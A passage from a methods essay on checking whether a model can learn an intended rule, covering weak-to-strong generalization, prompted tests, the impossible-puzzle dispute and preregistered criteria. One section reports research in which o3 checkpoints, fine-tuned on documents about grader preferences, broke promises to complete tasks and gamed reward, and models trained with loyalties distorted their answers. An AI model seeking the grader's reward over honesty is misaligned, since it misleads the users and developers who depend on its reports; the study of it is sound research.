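In those experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a supervisor to label unfamiliar data. They trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs and used it to label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet.

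They also used three of the WILDS datasets. These are the accuracies with ordinary training on weak labels:

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Animals, new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Land use, later years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The ceilings are far above the students' scores on all three shifted tasks. The strong model could therefore learn from these images when the labels were correct, and the students scored lower because of their labels.

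The ceiling for animals is probably too high, however. Jeon and colleagues split the pictures from the new cameras at random, so a network could identify animals by their familiar backgrounds, as in the original WILDS comparison. The student still barely improved on its supervisor, but the split makes the remaining 48 points a poor measure of how much better the labels needed to be.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. With three supervisors, it reached 52.8% on the animals, 73.7% on the tumours and 29.5% on land use. These scores are better than those from ordinary training but far below the ceilings.

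The shift had a much smaller effect when a text-generating model was aligned with human preferences. The student recovered 21.8% of the gap when its supervisor had trained on helpfulness data and then labelled harmlessness data, and 23.3% when the supervisor had trained on harmlessness data too. But the student had three times as many training examples in the shifted experiment, which may have hidden some of the damage from the shift.

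A known proxy can cause the same kind of failure. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a regression problem with a minority group, like the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. If the minority's share is the same in the supervisor's and the student's data, the student does better than its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may not do better even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

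Both models in this analysis can represent the correct rule exactly, so the failure does not come from an inability to represent it. Collecting more balanced pictures for the student without also retraining the supervisor on balanced pictures could therefore reduce the student's advantage.

### A ceiling model without pretraining

The ceiling is useful only if the large model learns well from correct labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues prove in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) that it may fail to without pretraining. They adapt a 2025 result by Taj Jones-McCormick and colleagues.

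In the simplified problem, an input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and the correct label is $f(v_* \cdot x)$. The function $f$ is fixed, and the model has to find the direction $v_*$, a vector of length 1. The model's guess, $w$, is also a vector of length 1. Training starts from a random $w$ and takes one small step for each of $N$ new examples, where $N$ is a fixed multiple of $d$. The direction is hard to find because $f$ has no overall linear or quadratic trend that would reveal it.

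The argument then runs as follows:

1. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $v_*$. The overlap $w \cdot v_*$ starts at around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which approaches zero as $d$ grows.
2. With so little overlap, each training step contains almost no signal about where $v_*$ lies, and the random variation between examples drowns it out. In the limit of large $d$, the model gets no closer to $v_*$ on average:

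$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_N - v_* \rVert^2 - \lVert w_0 - v_* \rVert^2 \,\Big| \to 0$$

3. Because both vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\,(w \cdot v_*)$. It starts close to 2 and stays there, so the trained model is no better than a random one.
4. The weak supervisor, by assumption, has an overlap with $v_*$ that doesn't shrink as $d$ grows, so it does better than the ceiling model, even though the ceiling model had only correct labels.

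In such a case $c$ is below $w$, and PGR is meaningless. Pretraining changes the outcome by giving the model a better start. Yao and colleagues represent pretraining as finding the direction in which the inputs vary most. They prove that if this direction is close enough to $v_*$ and the supervisor's errors are small enough, training on weak labels moves the model towards $v_*$ until those errors stop it from getting closer.

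The proof covers a very simple model and a limited number of examples, so it doesn't rule out success with much more data. The same model can learn the rule from a better starting point, so a ceiling model has to start from the same pretrained weights as the student.

Yao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real language models, using 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They froze each checkpoint, added a linear layer, and trained that layer as a reward model on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. Reward models built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat the smaller model that supplied their labels. Those built on later checkpoints beat it, and then the scores levelled off.

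The students' scores closely tracked how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from each frozen model, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on one harmlessness dataset. The early failures therefore look like an inability to learn the intended rule, and correct labels would probably not have helped those students much.

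## Prompted language models checked for understanding of the conditions

Researchers often test a language model without training it, by describing a task in a prompt and scoring the answers. They may do this because the company that owns the model won't release its weights, or because they want to know what the model can already do. A low score could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it answered a different question from the one in the prompt. Since there is no training run to repeat on unconfounded data, researchers have to use a prompt to check whether the model understood the task.

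### Adding in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 tasks that language models did fairly well and changed one assumption in each, such as the number base in addition. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. The column-by-column method is the same, so a model that has learned it in general should be able to add in either base. A model that has memorised sums, or a procedure that works only in base 10, should do worse in base 9.

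A model that ignored the words "base 9" would also do worse. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a "counterfactual comprehension check", an easier question that comes with the same description of the altered condition. For base 9, they asked for the next integer after a given number. After 28 comes 30 in base 9, but 29 in base 10. If $w$ is the usual condition and $w'$ the altered one, the check is a simple task $g$ with inputs $x$ for which

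$$g_{w'}(x) \neq g_w(x)$$

so a model that keeps to the usual condition gets them wrong.

These are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Altered condition | Usual score | Altered score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
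| Placing three objects on a map | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10.0% | 100% |

This was an early version of GPT-4. The other models in the study were GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a mid-sized PaLM-2. Newer models have long surpassed all four, so the scores here illustrate the method, not current abilities.

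### What a passed check rules out

GPT-4 answered 90% of the next-integer questions correctly, so it probably didn't just overlook the base in the additions. Misreading the base in a tenth of the additions would have lowered its accuracy by about 10 points, but its accuracy fell by 60. This estimate assumes that GPT-4 misread the base equally often in both tasks, which is uncertain because the check questions were in separate prompts.

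Wu and colleagues built a better check into the drawing task. They asked for code that draws an object upside down, and for a straight line at the top of the same picture. If the line comes out at the bottom, the model has applied the instruction to flip at least once in that answer. GPT-4 passed this check 99% of the time, but people recognised the object in only 51% of its flipped drawings, against 86% of its upright ones.

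When a model fails the check, its main score is much harder to interpret. GPT-3.5's score on the programs fell from 54.0% to 10.6%, but it got only 25.9% on the check, so it may have kept counting from 0. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that some drops are large enough to still suggest a dependence on the usual conditions. They also point out that failing the check only under the altered condition is a sign of this dependence. That seems right, but such a failure is evidence that the model can't switch conditions, not that it can't do the task after switching.

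The check is also a small task itself. One of the programming questions asks for item 4 of "qrstu", which is "t" when counting from 1 and "u" when counting from 0. A model that understood the new rule could still get this wrong because it is bad at running programs.

Passing a comprehension check leaves more questions open than passing a learnability check. Naming the next integer is easier than adding, so the 90% on that check is not the best accuracy a model could reach on addition in base 9. On the map task, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 both scored 100% on the check with the compass turned by 180 degrees, but PaLM-2 then placed all three objects correctly 91% of the time and GPT-4 only 9%. GPT-4 may have been unable to apply the new directions throughout the problem, or it may have reverted to the usual ones. Counting how many of its wrong answers would have been right on an ordinary map would help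 distinguish between these explanations.

The altered task can be harder as well. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. The altered task can also be easier than it looks. In the logic task, the researchers made the premises false by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones". A model could swap the words back and solve the familiar version.

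### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also contain solved examples, which are the closest substitute for training data when the model's weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues put up to 16 worked additions in the prompt, and GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 67.0% with two examples and to 88.4% with 16. So most of the original drop was not due to an inability to add in base 9, which the next-integer check could not have shown.

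The gains were levelling off by 16 examples, so Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the remaining gap. In base 8, which is more common in computing, the score reached 99.9%. Like base 9, base 8 has longer sums than base 10, so length probably doesn't explain why the base 9 score stayed lower.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which of two features a model follows when both fit the examples in its prompt equally well. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts. For instance, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so either sentiment or topic could explain the labels. They then tested the model on 1,200 disambiguating examples, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers followed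 each feature. The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002, which have long been surpassed. Both followed sentiment much more often than features such as length or punctuation.

The study has no separate test of each feature like the fine-tuning tasks in MSGS, but one of its settings comes close. In that setting, Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with disambiguating ones. The intended feature matched all 16 labels and the other feature matched eight, no better than chance, so these prompts were unconfounded. They used this setting to compare disambiguating examples with other ways of steering the model, such as instructions, and not as a condition for interpreting the model's preferences.

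Their results for text-davinci-002 on natural language inference show why such a condition would have helped. Here the researchers tried to make the model use a feature other than entailment, and the table gives the share of answers that followed it:

| Feature to use | Ambiguous examples | Half disambiguating | Best other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 66.0% | 95.5% (meaningful label words) |
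| Government text or telephone call | 39.5% | 85.4% | 97.7% (meaningful label words) |
| Length of the second sentence | 27.3% | 40.1% | 53.8% (explanations) |
| Negative words in the second sentence | 34.7% | 35.4% | 63.4% (instruction) |
| Words shared by the two sentences | 39.2% | 51.9% | 42.3% (explanations) |

For shared words, no prompt got the model clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The 39.2% is therefore poor evidence that the model was biased toward entailment over a shared-words rule, because it may have been unable to use that rule.

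By contrast, the model in the first row could recognise the genres but did poorly with numbered labels. Given unambiguous examples, it scored only 66.0% when the labels were 0 and 1, but 95.5% when they were words for the two genres. Si and colleagues suggest that prompting may work partly by helping a model recognise a task it already knows. A failed check with examples alone is therefore weak evidence of inability, and it makes sense to try several kinds of prompt and keep the best score, as Clymer and colleagues did with fine-tuning methods. But if a model passes only when given the label words, this doesn't establish that it can work out the rule from examples, only that it can apply it.

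### A dispute about impossible puzzles

A prompted test must also be possible to pass. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and newer models have since surpassed all three. In each of four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less working, although they had plenty of their output allowance left. The researchers concluded that such models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

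The dispute centred on two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $N$ disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a boat with $k$ seats, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

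Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and three seats, which was the boat the researchers had used for the larger puzzles. The models had scored zero for failing to do the impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle is solvable only if

$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k - 1$$

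which allows at most five pairs with three seats. As with the mazes where no route led to the cheese, the right ceiling for the larger puzzles was zero.

Lawsen also argued that long answers might exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per move, the Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes roughly $10(2^N - 1)$ tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000, but 13 need about 82,000. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that a model had to rewrite the whole list at every step. The correction weakens the objection considerably, because most of the models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges.

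Lawsen's remaining explanation is that the models cut their answers short. In someone else's replication, one output ended early, with the stated reason "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the models just stopped writing, which would have left a correct but unfinished list. Shojaee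 and colleagues excluded programs because they wanted to test step-by-step reasoning, not the ability to reproduce a well-known algorithm.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, but it didn't explain the failures on the smaller ones. In the most informative experiment on those failures, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with checkers. The models failed at about the same sizes as before. Together with Lawsen's programs, this suggests that in the Tower of Hanoi these models knew the method but couldn't carry it out accurately over many steps. This is weaker evidence about River Crossing, where nobody supplied a method. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web.

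*LEAD* (2026), a later study, also gives the model the method for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, and requires it to write the resulting position after every move. This distinguishes choosing a wrong move from carrying out a right one incorrectly. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at block-stacking, another of the four original puzzles, and that their reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of shrinking. The earlier failures on that puzzle were evidently not a permanent limit of reasoning models.

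However, long calculations remained difficult for some newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on logic circuits. Without tools, both failed when the circuits were deep enough. Every request to the company's servers at those depths had gone through, so failed requests were not the cause. Letting the models write and run code largely solved the problem. These models and the two Gemini models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since appeared.

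### Checking that a belief took hold

Some conditions are hard to state in a prompt because the model may recognise the prompt as a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the condition into the model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked whether language models do what their users and developers want or what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. What users and developers want is usually also what the grader rewards, so the two are confounded in the same way as shape and colour.

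The researchers wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, and fine-tuned two copies of each model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how a model behaves, so there is no behaviour to imitate. If $R$ is how often a copy breaks a promise in order to finish a task, the effect of the grader is

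$$R(\text{grader wants completion}) - R(\text{grader wants honesty})$$

The difference was 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run without safety training, and 16 points (40% − 24%) for an early checkpoint. OpenAI has since surpassed o3.

A small difference could also mean that the models hadn't learned what the documents said. In a parallel experiment on coding style, Højmark and colleagues checked this by asking the fine-tuned models directly which party preferred which style. All four o3 checkpoints they tested recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly. They also recalled the other party's preference at high rates, with no consistent change over training. Better recall on direct questions therefore doesn't explain why later checkpoints followed the grader more.

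Recall was less even in versions of gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight OpenAI model, that the researchers or an outside group had trained to have known tendencies. For the three worst cases, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on the documents about the poorly recalled party alone:

| Model's tendency | Party in the question | Recall after both sets of documents | Recall after one set |
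|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases OpenAI's leadership | EU law | 27% | 100% |
| Pleases the grader | OpenAI's leadership | 53% | 100% |
| Cheats on coding tests | Users | 71% | 99% |

This second round is a learnability check on the documents, and the models passed. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had held the beliefs all along and that their loyalties had distorted their answers. But the check shows only that a model can learn a belief from these documents, so the models may not have learned the beliefs when they trained on both sets at once. In a closer look at the worst case, the model recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers and then gave the one that would please OpenAI's leadership, which fits the researchers' conclusion. In another 33% it swapped the two preferences, which looks more like confusion.

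A model may also recall a belief when asked but not use it during a task. Later o3 checkpoints mentioned the preferences more often in their reasoning, which could by itself make them follow the grader more. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The grader's influence still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% whichever party they compared it with. However, on ten of the 14 coding tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. It also kept answers that recalled only the grader's preference, in which the model may not have noticed any conflict.

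The versions of gpt-oss-120b with known loyalties also served as positive controls for the whole method. The method correctly identified the models that pleased the grader and OpenAI's leadership on all four coding tests. The model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training. They needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that a zero result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the fine-tuning was poorly set up.

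## How the checks are reported

Some researchers use a learnability check to decide which of their results count, while others print it as one more score in a table. The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Unconfounded data | Pass criterion | What happened on failure | Role of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (MSGS) | Sentences in which a single feature predicts the label | 0.7 | The researchers excluded the model's results at that learning rate | Gate |
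| Fair inference test | A training set with every entry the reference learner needs | A perfect score by the reference learner | Did not arise | Gate on the data, not on the networks |
| Colored MNIST | Greyscale digits | None | Did not arise | Baseline |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds unrelated to the type of bird | None | Did not arise | Baseline |
| CoinRun | Levels with the coin in a random place | None | Did not arise | Part of a series of training mixtures |
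| Cheese in the corner | Mazes with α = 1 | None | Did not arise | Ceiling, with capability scores in an appendix |
| WILDS | Training sets that include part of the test distribution | No fixed score | The researchers left a dataset out of the benchmark | Ceiling and informal gate |
| Reward models (GENIES) | Up to 650 examples of the test task | None | Rare, since most ceilings were near 100% | Ceiling |
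| Weak-to-strong generalization | Correct labels | None | Tiny gaps produced enormous ratios in later work | Ceiling |
| Arithmetic in base 9 and similar tasks | Easy questions about the altered condition | None | The researchers still interpreted some large drops | Separate score beside the main one |

Only the sentence classifiers had to reach a fixed score before anyone interpreted their main results. The lack of a required score made little difference in most of the other experiments, because the learner did so well on the check that it would have met any sensible criterion.

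The role of the check matters more when the learner does badly. Suppose guessing gives 50%, and a learner scores 55% on the check and 54% on the shifted test. If the check is a gate, the researchers would set this learner aside. If it is a baseline, readers would see two poor scores and could judge them. But if it is only a ceiling, the result looks like a success, because the learner has recovered (54 − 50)/(55 − 50), or 80%, of the available improvement over guessing. It is safer to apply a gate first and calculate the ratio only for learners that pass.

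A drawback of gates is that they can exclude one of two results whose scores are practically the same, such as 0.69 and 0.71. Reporting the excluded results lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the exact threshold.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Researchers who choose a pass criterion after seeing the scores can set it just below a result they want to keep. Two papers from 2026 show how to prevent this.

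*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studied small language models that learned a rule early in training and later stopped following it. The rule was that a girl's name should be followed by "she", so "Sue cried because" should continue with "she". The proxy was to prefer "he", the more common pronoun in the training text. In one run, the model scored 0.94 on new sentences of this kind after 925 training steps and close to zero by step 3,500.

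As a control, they used sentences such as "Tom cried because", where the rule and the proxy agree. A run counts as valid only if its final control score is at least 0.8 and less than 0.15 below its peak. A run that peaked at 0.99 and ended at 0.83 would be invalid because it dropped by 0.16. These limits exclude models that have become bad at this type of sentence in general.

However, a model that always answers "he" would pass this control, so passing doesn't show that the model can still use the name. The same architecture kept the rule in all nine runs on a collection of simple stories that supported it more often, which is better evidence that the network could learn it. The control is more useful for testing attempts to restore the rule by adding examples, because a model that had only learned to say "she" everywhere would do well on the sentences about Sue but fail the ones about Tom.

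Li and Sreedhar made 42 predictions in advance, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were "unscoreable" because a validity condition failed. They never counted an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure, so their success rate was 22 out of 34, or 65%. Counting the unscoreable ones as passes would have made it 71%. Excluding these predictions sometimes lowered their success rate. In one experiment, the model lost the pronoun rule in all three runs, as they had predicted, but they discarded the result because their change to the training text had also damaged unrelated grammar in two of the runs.

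Even criteria fixed in advance can have gaps. One of the 22 predictions that passed covered four rules, two of which had no valid control result. It still passed because its criterion depended only on the sentences where rule and proxy conflict.

In *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, Xiao (2026) fixed both the criterion for the check and the conclusions that failing it would rule out. A language model completes programs that draw three-dimensional parts, and a header above each program lists features of the part, such as "circle" or "thin". Wrong headers made the finished parts match the intended design less closely, and Xiao wanted to know whether this was because the model had learned what the headers mean.

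The control was a second model, trained with every header moved to a different program so that it could learn almost nothing from them. If wrong headers hurt only the ordinary model, the damage must depend on what that model learned about headers. But a control that writes useless programs whatever the header says would also be unaffected by wrong ones, so Xiao required it to be reasonably competent. Its average score, the share of intended features that appear in the finished part, had to be at least 0.30 with both correct and wrong headers, in at least two of three training runs. The share of its programs that ran also had to be no more than 10 percentage points below that of a model trained without headers.

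If the control model failed, the protocol required the verdict "control invalid" and forbade the phrase "dissociation confirmed". These were the results:

| Training run | Control model, correct headers | Control model, wrong headers | Drop in the control model | Drop in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.273 | −0.006 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.016 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.410 | −0.003 | 0.230 |

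The first run missed the 0.30 floor, so the control passed on two runs out of three. It met the other requirement only because Xiao pooled the runs. Across all three runs, 54.7% of the control's programs executed, compared with 60.3% for the model trained without headers, but in the first run the figures were 41.7% and 58.3%. If every run had been required to pass, Xiao could not have drawn the conclusion. The two runs that passed show the same contrast, so the conclusion seems sound, but reporting only that the control passed would make the result look stronger than it was.

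*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when reasoning models can stop early, uses "preregistered" to mean that the researchers fixed the protocol in their own repository and recorded its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. They did not deposit it with an outside registry. No stopping rule met the most conservative of their three criteria, and they reported that as a finding instead of relaxing the criterion.

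*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce another team's results with resources for only four training runs. Before each run, the researchers wrote down what every possible outcome would and would not justify. Their prediction for one run was wrong, and the written statement prevented them from reinterpreting it afterwards.

### A control with no rule to learn

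A pass criterion should also be higher than the score a learner could get without the rule. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* measures that score with a control that gives each addition a random offset instead of a constant one. Of the 81 additions of two single-digit numbers, the model trains on 57, and the other 24 test whether it has learned the rule.

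When the rule is "add 18", the control's offsets run from 1 to 18. No strategy can predict them for the 24 new additions, so a model trained on the control should get about one in 18 right at best, or 1.3 of the 24. When the rule is "add 3", the offsets run only from 1 to 3, so a model that guesses among them should get about 8 of the 24 right.

Suppose a model trained on a real rule gets 12 of the 24 right. The toolkit compares this score with the control model's using a one-sided Fisher exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally likely to be right. That probability is about 0.002 if the rule is "add 18" and the control model got 2 right, but about 0.19 if the rule is "add 3" and the control model got 8 right. In the second case, 12 correct answers would be weak evidence of learning.

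Training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its training data, can't replace this comparison. In the manual's example run, the loss fell below 0.00002 both for "add 18" and for its control, because the model could memorise the control's 57 random answers as easily as it could fit the rule.

A model might also follow "add 18" just by adding a constant to sums it already knows. The toolkit therefore includes a conditional rule, which adds 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second and 9 otherwise. Under this rule, 5 + 3 is 26 and 3 + 5 is 17, so the model has to use the order of the numbers. The control shuffles the same answers among the additions.

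With only 24 test additions, the results are imprecise. Even if a control model gets none right, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate extends to about 14%. Each run of the toolkit also uses only one random seed and one split of the additions, so it can't show how much the results vary across seeds or splits.

Shuffling can create a pattern of its own. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes a program that learns one party's exceptions to a shared rule, with a gate that should admit only exceptions that fit the party's records better than chance. The researchers allowed the program to propose exceptions from shuffled records in at most 10% of cases. It proposed them in 46.3% of cases in one run and 76.0% in another, and the researchers reported that the gate had failed by their criterion. But part of the excess did not come from an error in the gate, because a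 stricter rule really did fit the shuffled records better.

### Data, budget and tuning

A pass is more convincing when the check used less data than the main experiment, and a failure is more convincing when it used more, because too little data can't explain the failure. The same applies to training time.

Researchers can often avoid the difference altogether. Li and Sreedhar changed pronouns in place, so the text stayed the same length. Xiao reassigned the existing headers, so each header appeared equally often in both models' data. Because there are few features to list, some reassigned headers were still correct by chance. Xiao reports that this happened for between 8.8% and 9.7% of them, so readers can tell how much of the original pattern remained.

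Tuning is harder to match. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 papers about problems with evaluation in machine learning. They found that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, which inflates its apparent advantage. In metric learning, fair comparisons showed that most of the supposed progress came from better underlying networks and unequal tuning budgets.

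In a learnability check, too little tuning lowers the ceiling. The learner may then seem unable to learn the rule, or its shifted score may look close to the best possible. Extra tuning can raise the ceiling above anything the original training could have reached. The choice of implementation can also affect the result. Liao and colleagues cite a comparison of implementations of one reinforcement learning algorithm in which the best had an average reward of nearly 2,000 and another had 500.

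A paper should therefore state how many settings the researchers tried in each experiment and which data they used to choose among them. Geiger and colleagues chose each network's settings by its score on development examples from the same source as the test. This gave the standard networks some help with the new combinations, which makes their failure more convincing. But the researchers trained with each setting for only three passes through the data before choosing. One of the successful networks, CompTreeNN, was still improving after four passes, so the search may have favoured settings that make a network learn quickly.

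Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 25 candidate models on each of their three smaller amounts of text and 10 on the largest. For each amount, they kept three models of the same size that were best at predicting text. They chose these models without regard to how they did on the control tasks or the ambiguous ones.

### Random seeds and dropped runs

Networks that differ only in their random seed can score very differently. In Geiger and colleagues' experiment, TreeNN averaged 53.7% over five runs, but one run reached 65.8% and the other four averaged only about 50.7%. A researcher who had trained a single network could have reported 65.8% or a score about 15 points lower.

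Researchers can also exploit this variation by adding seeds until a result passes. Li and Sreedhar required a result to hold in at least two of three seeds and prohibited adding seeds after anyone had seen whether it passed. They also trained a separate set of models, which they left unexamined for a later replication.

Dropping failed runs biases the reported score. Suppose ten networks take the learnability check, and eight score about 0.875 while two never get past 0.50. The average is 0.80, but dropping the two failures raises it to 0.875. The 0.875 measures how well the network does when training succeeds, and the 0.80 is what to expect from training it. If the main experiment keeps its failed runs, the check should too. It is reasonable to exclude a run interrupted by a power cut, but a network may get stuck because the rule is hard to learn.

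Excluding results that fail a check can also distort a comparison between models. In Warstadt and colleagues' study, the two features that lightly pretrained models struggled with account for 10 of the 20 ambiguous tasks, so the pooled results for lightly and heavily pretrained models can cover different mixes of tasks.

The same problem arises with individual outputs. In one version of Xiao's experiment, the headers were special tokens instead of ordinary words. The model averaged 0.376 with correct headers, compared with 0.406 for the model trained without headers. These averages count programs that didn't run as zero, and 47.7% of the programs with headers ran, compared with 60.3% of those without. Dividing each average by the share that ran gives the average score among programs that ran, which is 0.79 with headers and 0.67 without.

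Correct headers seem to hurt slightly when all programs are counted and to help considerably when only working ones are. The second comparison is misleading on its own, because the headers affect which programs run. Xiao treats results of this kind as descriptive and bases the main conclusions on all the programs.

### Uncertainty in the recovered share

The ten networks above give a ceiling of 0.80. Since their scores vary so much, its standard error is 0.05. Suppose guessing gives 0.50, and the networks trained on confounded data average 0.62 on the shifted test, with a standard error of 0.03. Write $g$ for the chance score, $c$ for the ceiling and $s$ for the shifted score. The recovered share is

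$$R = \frac{s-g}{c-g} = \frac{0.62-0.50}{0.80-0.50} = 0.40$$

Both $s$ and $c$ are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the share is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(s)^2 + R^2\,\mathrm{SE}(c)^2}}{c-g} = \frac{\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.40^2 \times 0.05^2}}{0.30} \approx 0.12$$

The networks therefore recovered an estimated 16% to 64% of the available improvement (rough 95% interval).

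Although the share recovered is imprecise, the raw scores clearly show that the networks do better than guessing and worse than the ceiling. The shifted score is 0.18 below the ceiling, which is three times the gap's standard error of about 0.06. The shifted score is also four standard errors above chance. A paper that reports only "40% recovered" omits both the uncertainty in that figure and the better-supported result.

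Dropping the two failed networks would raise the ceiling to 0.875, lower the share to 0.32, and make the ceiling look much more precise than it is. It is best to print all ten scores, because no network scored near the average of 0.80.

The formula becomes unreliable when the ceiling is close to chance. With a ceiling of 0.60 and the same standard errors, the share would be 1.2 and its standard error about 0.67. This is a milder form of the problem that produces extremely large ratios in the reward-model experiments. The errors may also not be independent, for instance because both groups of networks are tested on the same pictures. Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly resampling the networks and pictures, using the same resampled pictures for both groups, and recalculating the share each time.

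More test examples don't necessarily make a score more precise. At a score of 0.80, a test of 1,000 pictures contributes only about 0.013 to the standard error of 0.05, so most of the error comes from differences between networks. The examples may also not be independent. Xiao's 400 test programs gave the model only 298 distinct inputs, and 41 of the programs shared the same input. When Xiao averaged the results for each distinct input, the p-value for the harm from wrong headers in one training run rose from 0.011 to 0.098.

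### What reporting guidelines ask for

Three well-known guidelines cover parts of this information. The REFORMS checklist, for scientific studies that use machine learning, includes items on justifying baselines, explaining how models were chosen, quantifying uncertainty and giving evidence that the findings apply beyond the study's own data. GenBench evaluation cards classify a generalization experiment by its motivation, the type of generalization, and the type, source and location of the distribution shift. The checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, includes questions about training details, what the error bars measure, the computing resources used, and whether the project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example for failed runs.

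None of the three requires a learnability check. Answers to their questions about baselines and error bars would make a check easier to judge, but a paper could answer all of them without showing that its model could learn the intended rule.

Elangovan and colleagues come closer to asking for a learnability check. Borrowing from clinical research, they argue that researchers should establish a model's internal validity before testing it on outside data, which means making sure that its good score on the original task doesn't come from spurious patterns. They also want researchers to define the population of texts to which a result should apply, so that "out of distribution" has a definite meaning. This advice would help expose a proxy, but it doesn't include checking that the model can learn the intended rule.

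### A specimen report

A paper can describe the check in a few short paragraphs. For the squares and circles, with invented results, they might read:

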